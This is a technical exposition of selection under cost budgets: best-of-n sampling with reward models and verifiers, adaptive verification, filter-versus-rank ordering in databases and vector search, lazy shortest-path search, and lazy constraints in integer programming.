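The number of candidates at which the top incorrect score matches the top correct score is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the top scores match at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, they match at about 7. The formula leaves out the share of answers that are correct, so it gives only a rough scale for the best n.

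Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. This condition doesn't determine what happens at large n, so accuracy can rise at first and fall later, a pattern Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. It can also fall first and then recover, or move in one direction throughout. A test with a handful of candidates therefore doesn't show how accuracy will change with thousands.

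Even when the chance of failure approaches zero as n grows, it can fall slowly. With a perfect selector and a pass rate of 0.1, going from 16 to 32 candidates reduces the chance of failure from 18.5% to 3.4%. But when candidates are selected by normally distributed scores, the chance of failure shrinks at best like a power of n. For example, if the standard deviation of scores is √2 times as large for correct answers as for incorrect ones, doubling a large n only about halves the chance of failure. If the standard deviations are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, the chance of failure shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

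To see which case applies in practice, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of pairs. In about 71% of all pairs, correct answers had the higher mean but incorrect answers had the wider spread, which is the condition for a rise followed by a fall.

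Accuracy did not necessarily fall for most problems in the range tested. With one of the smaller reward models, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% with 32 candidates to 37.3% with 8,192, even though it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems where reward hacking occurred. For some problems, the predicted decline may begin only at much larger n. A normal distribution also fit the scores for some problems poorly.

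Yano and colleagues propose stopping early when the scores suggest that a decline is near. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and applies the formula above. With a limit of 8,192 candidates, this reduced computation by 21% to 32% for the four reward models in their detailed table. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points for three of them and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth. On the problems with reward hacking, accuracy with the reward model from the previous paragraph ended at 7.9% instead of 3.7%. Stopping early therefore mostly saves computation. It recovers only a small part of the accuracy that a reliable check could recover, because a check can reject a high-scoring wrong answer and move on to the next candidate.

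### When to draw and when to check

A program that can verify its candidates doesn't have to fix n and v in advance. It can alternate between drawing and checking until something passes. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, ask how to do this at the lowest cost. Drawing and scoring a candidate costs c_rew, and checking one costs c_ver. With N_rew draws and N_ver checks, the total is

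J = c_rew × N_rew + c_ver × N_ver.

The program may stop only when a candidate has passed. If it never finds one, the cost counts as infinite, so the analysis covers only problems where the generator has some chance of producing a candidate that passes.

Suppose first that the program knows how scores are distributed and knows h(r), the probability that a candidate with score r passes. Let J\* be the lowest expected cost of starting from scratch. Checking a candidate costs c_ver and saves the remaining cost J\* with probability h(r). It is worthwhile if h(r) × J\* is greater than c_ver, which means that h(r) must exceed a threshold τ\* = c_ver/J\*. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the best procedure checks every candidate above this threshold as soon as it appears and discards every candidate below it. The threshold is the only solution of

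c_ver × E[max(h(R) − τ\*, 0)] = τ\* × c_rew,

where E is the average over the score R of a random candidate. Dividing both sides by τ\* gives the reason: at the threshold, the average saving from one more candidate equals the cost of drawing it.

For example, suppose drawing a candidate uses 1 unit of resources and checking one uses 10. One candidate in five has a high score, and 40% of those pass. The rest have low scores, and 2.5% of them pass. Overall, 10% of candidates pass.

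| Rule | Expected cost per draw | Chance of success per draw | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every candidate | 1 + 10 = 11 | 0.10 | 110 |
| Check only high scores | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | 0.08 | 37.5 |

The threshold is 10/37.5, or about 27%, so only high-scoring candidates are worth checking. The second rule discards a fifth of the candidates that would have passed, but uses about a third as many resources. If a draw took 10 units of resources and a check took 1, it would be best to check every candidate.

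This procedure never ranks its candidates. It decides on each one separately and keeps none for later, because it can use h to estimate whether a better option is likely to appear. Ranking becomes useful when h is unknown.

### Searching without knowing the threshold

In practice, nobody knows h for a new problem. Dughmi and colleagues assume only that h never decreases, so a candidate with a higher score is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower score. The scores only need to put candidates in a useful order, and they don't have to be accurate probabilities.

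Their algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds of increasing size. In each round, it does the following:

1. It draws new candidates and adds them to all earlier ones it hasn't checked.
2. It ranks this whole pool by score.
3. It checks from the top down, up to the round's limit, and stops if a candidate passes.
4. It removes the candidates that failed and goes on to the next round.

With a draw cost of 1 and a check cost of 10, the published rules give these limits for the first four rounds.

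| Round | New candidates | Most checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 64 | 24 |
| 4 | 128 | 48 |

The expected cost is at most 154 times J\*, the cost for a program that knows h and the distribution of scores. To prove this, Dughmi and colleagues compare ADAP with a rule that checks every candidate above some fixed score. If a random candidate has probability s of exceeding that score and passing, about 1/s draws are likely to include one that does both. Eventually a round is large enough to make this many draws and check every high scorer among them. The cost limit roughly doubles from round to round, so all the earlier rounds together cost at most about as much as this one. Later rounds add little to the expected cost because the chance of reaching them falls very quickly.

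A factor of 154 is too large to usefully predict how much computation a problem will take. It matters that the factor is the same for every problem, because easy problems then still take little computation. A program that always draws 500 candidates doesn't guarantee this, since it draws 500 even for a problem it could have solved with two.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about scores. Suppose there are 100 equally common scores and only candidates with one particular score pass the check. Drawing a candidate takes 1 unit of work and checking one takes 10. A program that is given the passing score draws 100 candidates on average and checks one, which takes 110 units. A program without that information has to try the scores one after another, about 50 on average, and the checks alone take more than 500 units. If a check took 1,000 units, the totals would be 1,100 and over 50,000.

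Dughmi and colleagues prove that, without an assumption of this kind, any method can require at least a quarter of min(S, c_ver/c_rew) times as much work as the informed one. S is the largest number of places where a single passing score could be, given what the program knows. Another of their algorithms comes within a constant factor of this limit, so the limit can't be raised by more than that factor. When a check takes about as much work as a draw, the loss is small even if the scores are useless, because the program can check everything it draws.

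ADAP stops drawing as soon as a candidate passes, so it may not return the best one. The candidate it returns has the highest score of all the permitted candidates drawn so far, since every candidate that ranked above it has failed. In that sense, ADAP agrees with filter-then-rank. But the next candidate might have scored higher. Also, the score predicts whether a candidate will pass, which may not be what the user wants to maximize. For example, a user who wants the fastest program that passes the tests instead gets the one that looked most likely to be correct.

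### Results on mathematics and coding

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on problems from HMMT, a high-school mathematics contest, and on medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, a small language model produced 512 candidates and a reward model scored them. A check compared a contest answer with the published one or ran a program on hidden tests. A draw cost 1 and a check cost 10. They compared ADAP with fixed policies, which always draw a set number of candidates and check a set number of the highest-scoring ones.

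| | Draws | Checks | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ADAP | 274 | 155 | 1,819 | 100% |
| Mathematics, best fixed policy at equal cost | 266 | 155 | 1,816 | 74.4% |
| Coding, ADAP | 140 | 61 | 748 | 100% |
| Coding, best fixed policy at equal cost | 426 | 32 | 746 | 88.0% |

The figures for ADAP's draws, checks and cost are averages. A fixed policy needed 2.9 times ADAP's cost in mathematics and 5.5 times in coding to succeed on every trial. Problems varied so much in difficulty that a fixed policy with a budget large enough for the hardest ones wasted most of it on the rest. ADAP kept its advantage at check costs of 1, 10, 20 and 30, where the best fixed policy at equal cost succeeded on 74% to 90% of trials.

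However, the 100% success rate follows from the design. The experiment included only problems for which at least one of the 512 candidates was correct, which left 27 of the 60 mathematics problems and 83 of the coding problems. ADAP keeps searching until it finds a correct candidate, so the experiment measures how much work that took.

Including the 33 unsolvable mathematics problems would change the comparison. If ADAP drew and checked all 512 candidates for each of them, it would spend 5,632 per problem and find nothing. Its average over all 60 problems would then be about 3,900, compared with 1,816 for the fixed policy. A practical version of ADAP needs a rule for giving up, and with any such rule it will sometimes abandon a problem it would have solved in one more round.

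The mathematics scores were also a weak guide to correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem, the correct one scored higher 60% of the time on average, compared with 87% in coding. On 30% of the mathematics problems, the scores did no better than chance, so the assumption behind the guarantee probably fails for some problems. ADAP still found a correct answer to each problem because it kept checking, but it needed 155 checks on average, compared with 61 in coding.

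Policies matched to each problem's difficulty can do better than ADAP. Dughmi and colleagues also sorted the problems by pass rate and gave each group its own fixed policy, chosen with hindsight. With ten groups, these policies cost about half as much as ADAP in mathematics and 63% as much in coding. With three groups, they cost more than ADAP in both. ADAP's advantage is thus largest when nobody can predict the difficulty.

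### Checking part of an answer

Each check so far has assessed a whole candidate. Some tasks have no reliable check for a whole answer, but part of the answer can be checked. For instance, a description of a medical scan may name the right organ but the wrong disease. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides candidates into claims and checks those claims within a limited budget.

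Checking a single claim can affect many candidates. If the check confirms that the scan shows a lung, it supports every candidate that mentions a lung and counts against every candidate that denies it. In the ideal case, 64 candidates contain every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Six checks of single claims then identify the correct candidate, whereas a program that checks whole candidates needs 60 checks for a success rate above 95%. Real candidates rarely cover every combination. If all the leading candidates make the same claim, checking it doesn't help choose between them.

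The program therefore estimates at each step how much each available check would improve the final choice, divides this by the resources the check requires, and makes the check with the highest result, rather than working down the ranking. If it can't make any checks, it returns the best-of-n choice. The checks don't enforce permission because they adjust scores without removing candidates, so a candidate can fail a check on one claim and still be chosen.

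Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates for each question. They started from a majority vote among the candidates. Their budget of 16 units covered either two checks of whole answers, at 8 units each, or four checks in which a vision model judged single claims, at 4 units each.

| Dataset | Gain over majority vote (percentage points) | Gain over random checks (percentage points) |
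|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 0.26 | 1.11 |
| PathVQA | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The gains over the majority vote are small, and they are statistically distinguishable from zero only for PathVQA and PMC-VQA. The gain over random checks is clear only for VQA-Med, where random checks did worse than the majority vote. The comparison with random checks also favors the new method, because only the new method could check whole answers. When both could check only claims, the gain on MedXpertQA-MM fell from 0.35 to 0.15 points. The reliability estimates for each kind of check also came from the same questions used to test the method.

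Poor checks explain much of this, because sharing a check among 16 candidates helps little if the check is barely better than guessing. The vision model's judgments of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 means that a check can't tell good candidates from bad ones. Its judgments of whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72.

Selection also fails when none of the candidates is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' results on MedXpertQA-MM, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions. For 706 of them, all 16 candidates were wrong, so no selection method could have returned a correct answer.

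### When the check itself makes mistakes

Even a check of whole candidates may accept some that it should reject. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts a correct candidate with probability T and a wrong one with probability F. If a share p of the candidates is correct, the share of accepted candidates that are really correct is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

With p = 0.1, T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, only two-thirds of the candidates that pass verification are correct. If scores are unrelated to correctness, lazy verification therefore returns a wrong candidate in a third of the runs in which it returns anything. Drawing more candidates makes an empty result less likely but doesn't change this share. If wrong candidates tend to score higher, the share is larger, because lazy verification checks more of them before it reaches a correct one.

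Repeating the check and taking a majority vote can raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct, but it can also lower it, because the verifier accepts some wrong candidates most of the time. Suppose the verifier accepts each correct candidate 90% of the time. Among wrong candidates, it accepts one in ten 70% of the time and never accepts the rest. A single check then accepts correct candidates at a rate of T = 0.9 and wrong ones at a rate of F = 0.07, so 58.8% of accepted candidates are correct. A majority of three checks raises T to 0.972 and F to 0.078, which lowers the share to 57.9%. In general, extra checks improve the share only if they lower the ratio of F to T.

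## Which should come first when the budget is limited?

Even when filter-then-rank and the full scan select the same option, one can take far more work than the other. Suppose a menu has N options, of which m are permitted, and that checking one option takes c units of work and scoring one takes s. Filter-then-rank checks all N options and scores the m that pass, while a full scan scores all N and checks them in ranked order down to position r\*.

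| Procedure | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Filter-then-rank | N × c + m × s |
| Full scan | N × s + r\* × c |

Take 1,000 options with 50 permitted. If permission is unrelated to utility, the scan makes 19.6 checks on average.

| | Check costs 10, scoring costs 1 | Check costs 1, scoring costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter-then-rank | 10,050 | 1,500 |
| Full scan (average) | 1,196 | 10,020 |

Either order uses a lot of the budget when it applies the more resource-intensive operation to the whole menu. By the two formulas, filter-then-rank uses less than rank-then-filter exactly when c/s is below (N − m)/(N − r\*). Here that threshold is 950/980.4, or about 0.97, so the operation that uses fewer resources per action should almost always come first.

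This rule of thumb can fail when most options are permitted, because filtering then saves little scoring. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 options are permitted and the 100 forbidden ones rank highest, so r\* = 101. If checking an option uses 1 unit of the budget and scoring it uses 5, filtering first uses 5,500 units and the full scan uses 5,101, even though a check uses less of the budget than scoring does.

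The rule can also fail when forbidden options rank highest. If all 950 forbidden options outrank the 50 permitted ones, r\* is 951. If each check uses 10 units of the budget and each scoring uses 1, ranking first then uses 10,510 units, which is 460 more than filtering first. This is the worst case for a menu with 50 permitted options. If permission is unrelated to utility, ranking first saves almost 9,000 units on average.

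### Several checks of different cost

A rule often combines several checks, and an option must pass all of them. A program can stop testing an option at its first failure, so the order of the checks affects how much computation is needed but not whether the option passes.

Suppose check A uses an amount a of the budget per option and passes a share p of the options, while check B uses b and passes a share q. Running A first uses a + p × b per option, and running B first uses b + q × a. A should go first when it rejects more options per unit of budget, which means (1 − p)/a is greater than (1 − q)/b. Comparing neighboring checks this way gives the best order for any number of checks, provided that each check's pass rate doesn't depend on which options the others have removed.

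For example, suppose A uses 1 unit of the budget per option and rejects 5% of options, while B uses 10 units and rejects 90%. B should go first, because that order uses an average of 10.1 units per option, compared with 10.5 if A goes first. If A rejected 10%, A should go first, because the average would be 10 units instead of 10.1.

*Predicate Migration* (Hellerstein and Stonebraker, 1993) took this rule from earlier work on job scheduling and applied it to database conditions that are slow to check. Databases had usually applied all conditions as early as possible, in no particular order, on the assumption that checking them took almost no time. One test query searched for satellite maps from a certain week and frequency channel that showed more than 1% snow cover. Measuring snow cover requires analyzing the image, while the week and channel are ordinary table entries. Putting the image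 analysis last cut the query's running time from over 20 minutes to about three seconds.

Under this rule, scoring always goes last because it rejects nothing. That order is correct if the program has to check every option, for instance to list all the permitted ones. But a full scan down the ranking stops at the first permitted option. The rule doesn't count the checks this saves, so it can't determine whether to rank first when only the best permitted option is needed.

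Language models have made computationally intensive checks common again. *Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes Snowflake's database engine, in which a query condition can be a question to a language model. In one example, a user wants papers from certain years that discuss energy efficiency in databases in the abstract and contain a particular kind of figure. Applying every condition as early as possible takes 110,000 model calls, while filtering by date first and asking about images only for papers not yet ruled out takes 330. In a test on 1,000 newspaper articles, putting the model's check after an ordinary condition made the query up to seven times as fast.

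Sometimes it is better to run the expensive check early, though. Queries often combine two tables, which can repeat a row many times. If each article matches two rows of another table, checking after the tables are combined doubles the number of model calls. In Snowflake's tests, checking late was better when combining the tables reduced the number of rows, and checking early was better when it increased the number. An engine that chose when to check by estimating the total cost of model calls did best throughout. *iPDB* (2026) also moves such checks earlier or later depending on cost. Hellerstein and Stonebraker avoid the repeated work by storing each answer, so a repeated row needs only a lookup.

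All these methods need pass rates, but nobody knows in advance how many documents will pass a check written as a plain-English question. A document's similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether it will pass. In *Larch*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a question about military activities with a set of government reports, and the reports most similar to the question all failed the check.

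Larch instead trains a small model while the query runs. Each answer from the language model updates its pass-rate estimates, which the program uses to order the checks for each row. This lowered token costs by 6% to 30% compared with earlier methods, which estimate one pass rate per check from a sample. A more complex version that learns the whole ordering strategy by trial and error did less well. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) also concludes that good estimates of pass rates matter more here than a more sophisticated planner.

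### Choosing the order by pass rate

In vector search, an index can find close items without scoring the whole collection, so ranking first takes less computation than N × s. This weakens the apparent case for filtering first, which is that a check usually takes much less computation than comparing vectors.

Suppose an ideal index delivers items in exact order of closeness and scores only the ones it delivers. If a share p of the items is permitted and permission is unrelated to closeness, finding j permitted items takes about j/p scorings. Filtering first takes p × N. The two are equal when

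p = √(j/N).

For ten results from a million items, filtering first and using an ideal index both score about 3,200 items when about 0.32% of items pass the filter. Filtering first takes less scoring only below this pass rate. Real indexes score more items than an ideal one, so the switching point is higher in practice.

In *FAVOR*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used measurements to set the threshold at a pass rate of 1%. Their program estimates the pass rate from a random sample of the collection. Below 1%, it filters first and compares the query with every permitted item. Otherwise, it searches a graph index and adds a penalty to the distance of forbidden items, so the search tends to move towards permitted ones. Milvus's limit of 93% forbidden items is equivalent to a pass rate of 7%. Neither figure is a general rule, because the right threshold depends on the index, the size of the collection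 and the number of results.

For a sample of n items from a collection of N, the estimated pass rate has a typical relative error of

√((1 − p)/(n × p) × (1 − n/N)).

Song and colleagues put this relative error at around 1% for a pass rate near 1% and a 1% sample of a million items. But their formula gives about 10%, so the estimated pass rate would typically fall between 0.9% and 1.1%. The larger error should do little harm, because the two methods should perform similarly near a well-chosen threshold.

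More seriously, a random sample measures the pass rate of the whole collection, not the pass rate near the query. If 5% of all items pass but almost none of the close ones do, the program chooses graph search even though it suits the query badly. The choice can also affect the answer, because graph search can miss some of the closest permitted items.

Choosing between checking permission before and after ranking may not be enough. In *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors*, Iff, Brügger and colleagues (2025) describe filtering first as most efficient when few items pass the filter, and filtering during or after the search as most efficient when many do. When a moderate share pass, they recommend an index that organizes items by both their vectors and their attributes.

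### When the budget runs out

Now suppose the budget is 600 units, too small for either procedure to finish. Checking an option uses 10 units and scoring it uses 1. The menu again has 1,000 options, of which 50 are permitted, and permission is unrelated to utility. Filter-then-rank would need 10,050 units and a full scan about 1,196.

A program that filters first can use 590 of the budget to check 59 random options, which leaves 10 for scoring those that pass. On average, 2.95 options pass. The chance that none pass is C(950, 59)/C(1000, 59), or about 4%.

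A program that ranks first can use 400 units of a 600-unit budget to score 400 random options and the other 200 to check the top 20. It returns nothing about 35% of the time, the same as when it checks the top 20 from the whole menu. But any option it returns is among the top 5% of those it scored.

The program can also divide the budget differently between scoring and checking. The table's fourth column gives the average share of the menu that the returned option outscores, counting only cases where an option is returned.

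| Options scored | Options checked | Returns nothing | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 (those that pass) | 59 | 4% | 72% |
| 100 | Up to 50 | 7% | 84% |
| 200 | Up to 40 | 12% | 93% |
| 400 | Up to 20 | 35% | 98% |

Which row is best depends on what the chooser needs. Filtering first is best for someone who needs any permitted option, since it finds one 96% of the time. Scoring 400 options is best for someone who can only use an option from the top 5% of the menu, since it finds one a little over 60% of the time, compared with about 14% for filtering first. If an empty result counts as outscoring 0% of the menu, the average share of the menu outscored in the four rows is 69%, 78%, 82% and 63%, so scoring 200 options does better on average than both extremes.

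None of these plans reliably finds the best permitted option on the whole menu. Filtering first finds it only if it is among the 59 options checked, which happens 5.9% of the time. Scoring 400 and checking 20 finds it about 37% of the time.

If the amounts of budget used by each check and each score are swapped, filtering first returns an option more often and tends to choose a better one. With a budget of 600, a program that filters first can check about 400 options and score the 20 or so that pass. It almost never returns nothing, and its choice outscores about 95% of the menu. A program that ranks first can score 59 options and check ten. It returns nothing 60% of the time, and otherwise its choice outscores about 92% of the menu.

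A correlation between utility and permission can also determine which step should come first. Suppose the 100 best options are forbidden and the 50 permitted ones are spread among the other 900. The program scores 400 options, about 40 of which come from the forbidden 100, and these fill the top 20. Ranking first then almost always returns nothing. Filtering first still fails only 4% of the time, because a random sample's chance of containing a permitted option depends only on the pass rate.

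When neither the pass rate nor the correlation is known, a program can adjust as it goes, as ADAP does when it alternates between drawing candidates and checking them.

### Stopping early with proof

A program that checks permission after ranking can leave most options unchecked and still establish that it has found the best permitted one. To do so, it needs a *certificate*, a bound proving that no unchecked option has higher utility than the permitted option already found.

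The full scan has the simplest kind of certificate. On the eight-option menu, d passes with a utility of 7. The next option in the ranking has a utility of 6, so no later option can beat d and the scan can stop.

If exact scores are expensive, a program can use cheap upper bounds instead.

| Option | Upper bound | Utility | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | yes |
| B | 9 | 8 | no |
| C | 8 | 7 | yes |
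| D | 6 | 5 | yes |

The program repeatedly takes the option with the highest upper bound on utility, then scores and checks it. A is permitted and has a utility of 6, but B's utility could be as high as 9, so the program continues. B turns out to be forbidden, and C is permitted with a utility of 7. D's utility can be at most 6, so the program returns C without scoring or checking D.

The bounds are useful even if the budget runs out first. After A and B, the program has a permitted option worth 6, and no remaining option can be worth more than 8. It can return A and report that A is at most 2 below the best permitted option.

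The proof holds only if the bounds are correct. If D had a true utility of 9 despite its "upper bound" of 6, the program would still return C and wrongly report it as the best. Some vector databases decide when to stop by counting the results that pass, but that count doesn't prove that the best one has been found.

### Lazy search for a shortest path

Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, apply this idea to robots. A planner represents a robot's possible positions as points and the movements between them as edges, then looks for the shortest path from start to goal that doesn't hit anything. Finding the shortest path is quick if collisions are ignored, but checking each edge for collisions takes much longer.

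Their algorithm, LazySP, first assumes that every edge is free. It then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the shortest path, using the true length of every edge it has checked and an optimistic estimate for the others.
2. If it has already checked every edge on that path, it returns the path.
3. Otherwise, it checks at least one unchecked edge on the path. If the edge is blocked, its length becomes infinite.

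Suppose three separate routes lead to the goal, each with two edges, and their lengths are 4, 5 and 7 if unblocked. LazySP starts with the route of length 4 and finds that its second edge is blocked. It then checks the route of length 5, finds both edges free, and returns it. It never checks the third route, which would be longer even if it were free.

The returned path is optimal because its length contains no estimates and is no greater than the optimistic length of any other path, which is no greater than that other path's true length. If an estimate may exceed the true length by up to a factor of ε, the returned path is at most ε times as long as the best one.

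LazySP resembles a scan of all paths in order of length, but it doesn't have to list them. Each check also gives more information, because one blocked edge rules out every path that uses it.

Dellin and Srinivasa tested several ways of choosing which edge to check next. A home robot had to move its arm to a mug, carry the mug to a bin and return, on graphs with more than 23,000 edges. A standard method, which checks all the edges leaving each point it explores, checked 949 edges per problem on average and took 270 seconds. The lazy versions checked between 48 and 75. Most took 6 to 8 seconds, but one took over 3,400 seconds despite checking only 57 edges. It simulated 1,000 possible worlds before each check, so choosing the edges took longer than checking fewer of them saved.

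Later work supports both the method and this caution. *The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning* (Haghtalab, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a probabilistic model, the number of checks LazySP makes is asymptotically optimal in the worst case. But LazySP must repair its search after every blocked edge. *Lazy Receding Horizon A\* for Efficient Path Planning in Graphs* (2018) limits how far ahead the search looks before it checks an edge, which means more checks but fewer repairs. *Generalized Lazy Search for Robot Motion Planning* (Mandalika, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses past experience of which edges tend to be blocked to decide when to switch between searching and checking.

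### Ranking routes under a time limit

In LazySP, one blocked edge is enough to make a path forbidden. Some rules, however, apply only to the path as a whole. If a courier wants the cheapest route that takes no more than six hours, a route can exceed that limit even when every road on it is allowed.

*A dual algorithm for the constrained shortest path problem* (Handler and Zang, 1980) proposed two methods. According to *An improved solution algorithm for the constrained shortest path problem* (Santos, Coutinho-Rodrigues and Current, 2007), the simpler one lists routes from the cheapest upwards and stops at the first that meets the time limit. This is a full scan in which the program works out only as much of the ranking as it needs. It has the usual weakness that a great many cheap routes may exceed the time limit.

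The other method ranks routes by a score that adds a time penalty to the cost. With a weight w of 2 and a limit of six hours, the score is cost + 2 × (time − 6).

| Route | Cost | Hours | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| D | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| E | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| F | 21 | 3 | 15 |

If the program lists routes by cost, it rejects A, B and C before reaching D. If it lists them by combined score, E comes first. E is permitted and costs 15, but a cheaper permitted route may exist, so the program continues. D is next, and it is permitted and costs 14. The program can stop there because the next route, F, has a combined score of 15, which is higher than D's cost.

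The search can stop because a permitted route takes at most six hours, so its penalty is zero or negative and its cost is at least its combined score. Every route not yet listed has a combined score of at least 15, so any permitted one among them costs at least 15, which is more than D. This lower bound holds for any nonnegative weight, but a well-chosen weight lets the search stop sooner.

Handler and Zang search for the weight that gives the strongest bound and then rank routes only if a gap remains. Santos and colleagues instead compute a weight in advance from the cheapest route, the fastest route and the time limit. They compared all three methods on 900 problems, with networks of up to 40,000 points and 800,000 roads.

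| | Routes listed, tightest limit | Seconds, tightest limit | Seconds, loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by cost | Over 107,000 | 18.6 | 1.9 |
| Handler and Zang's weight | 5.2 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Santos and colleagues' weight | 7.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

These are averages, and the first row understates the work for the tightest limit, because ranking by cost ran out of memory on 57% of those problems. With the loosest limit, ranking by cost was the fastest method on average, because many low-cost routes meet that limit and calculating a weight takes longer than reading down the list.

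### Adding constraints only when a solution breaks them

In an *integer program*, a solver chooses whole numbers to maximize or minimize a total, subject to constraints. Santos and colleagues write the courier's problem this way, with a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road. Without the time limit, it becomes a shortest-path problem, which is much easier to solve.

Some problems have too many constraints to write down. Suppose a salesman wants the cheapest tour of 20 cities. The solver can easily require two chosen roads at every city, but the cheapest solution may then consist of several separate loops. Ruling this out in advance takes one constraint for every way of splitting the cities into two groups of at least three, or about half a million in total.

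With *lazy constraints*, the solver first finds the cheapest solution without these and checks whether it is a single tour. If the solution contains a separate loop, the solver adds a constraint requiring at least two roads between the cities in that loop and the rest, then solves the problem again. It repeats this until the solution is a single tour.

Leaving out constraints can add solutions but can't remove any. The shortest solution of the reduced problem is therefore no longer than the shortest valid tour. If that solution is itself a valid tour, no other tour is shorter. Like a blocked edge in LazySP, each new constraint rules out many forbidden solutions at once, so the solver often needs only a small fraction of the half million constraints.

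This works only if the check detects every kind of violation and the solver proves that its solution to the reduced problem is optimal. If the check misses a kind of violation, the solver may return a forbidden solution. If the solver stops at a solution that is merely good, a solution that passes the check will be permitted, but there may be a better permitted one.

### What an empty result means

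A search that returns nothing has either proved that no permitted option exists or stopped before finding one. These cases call for different responses, but a program that returns an empty list for both makes them indistinguishable.

The obvious way to prove that no option is permitted is to check every one. If the menu has no structure, there is no shortcut, and filtering first takes less work because it scores nothing. Bounds can make the proof much shorter. LazySP can stop as soon as its shortest path has infinite length, even with many edges unchecked, because the blocked edges it has found already cut off the goal. In the courier example, finding the fastest route is enough, because if that route takes more than six hours, so does every other. Similarly, if an integer program has no solution with some constraints left out, it has none with all of them included.

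A search that stops early does not prove that no permitted action exists. When Santos and colleagues ranked routes by cost, the program ran out of memory on 23% of the 900 problems before finding a permitted route. All 900 had one, because the researchers had set each time limit above the time of the fastest route.

Failed checks can still be evidence about the unchecked options. If 59 randomly chosen options all fail, we can be 95% confident that the pass rate is below about 5%, but on a menu of 1,000, dozens of options could still be permitted. If the 20 highest-ranked options fail, we learn even less about the rest, because forbidden options may be concentrated at the top.

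A program should therefore report which of four situations it is in.

| What the search has established | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| It has a permitted option that nothing unchecked can beat | Take it as the best |
| It has a permitted option, but an unchecked one might be better | Take it as the best so far, or keep searching |
| No permitted option exists | Use an agreed fallback, or ask someone to change the rule or the menu |
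| It has found no permitted option yet | Keep searching, try the other order, or use a fallback known to be permitted |

Further search is pointless in the third situation, but it may be enough in the fourth, where asking someone to relax the rule would be premature.

The distinction matters most when a rule has an exception for emergencies. Suppose a courier firm allows toll roads only if no free route arrives in time. Running out of search budget before finding such a route does not satisfy this condition. If it did, a program could make toll roads permissible by searching less. To use the exception, the program needs proof, for instance that even the fastest free route arrives too late.

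Some systems have to act before they can finish the search or prove anything, so they need a permitted option before they look for a better one. The method of Santos and colleagues computes the fastest route first. If that route meets the time limit, the program stores it as the best so far and replaces it only with cheaper permitted routes. Stopping the search after that always leaves a route that arrives on time, though perhaps not the cheapest.
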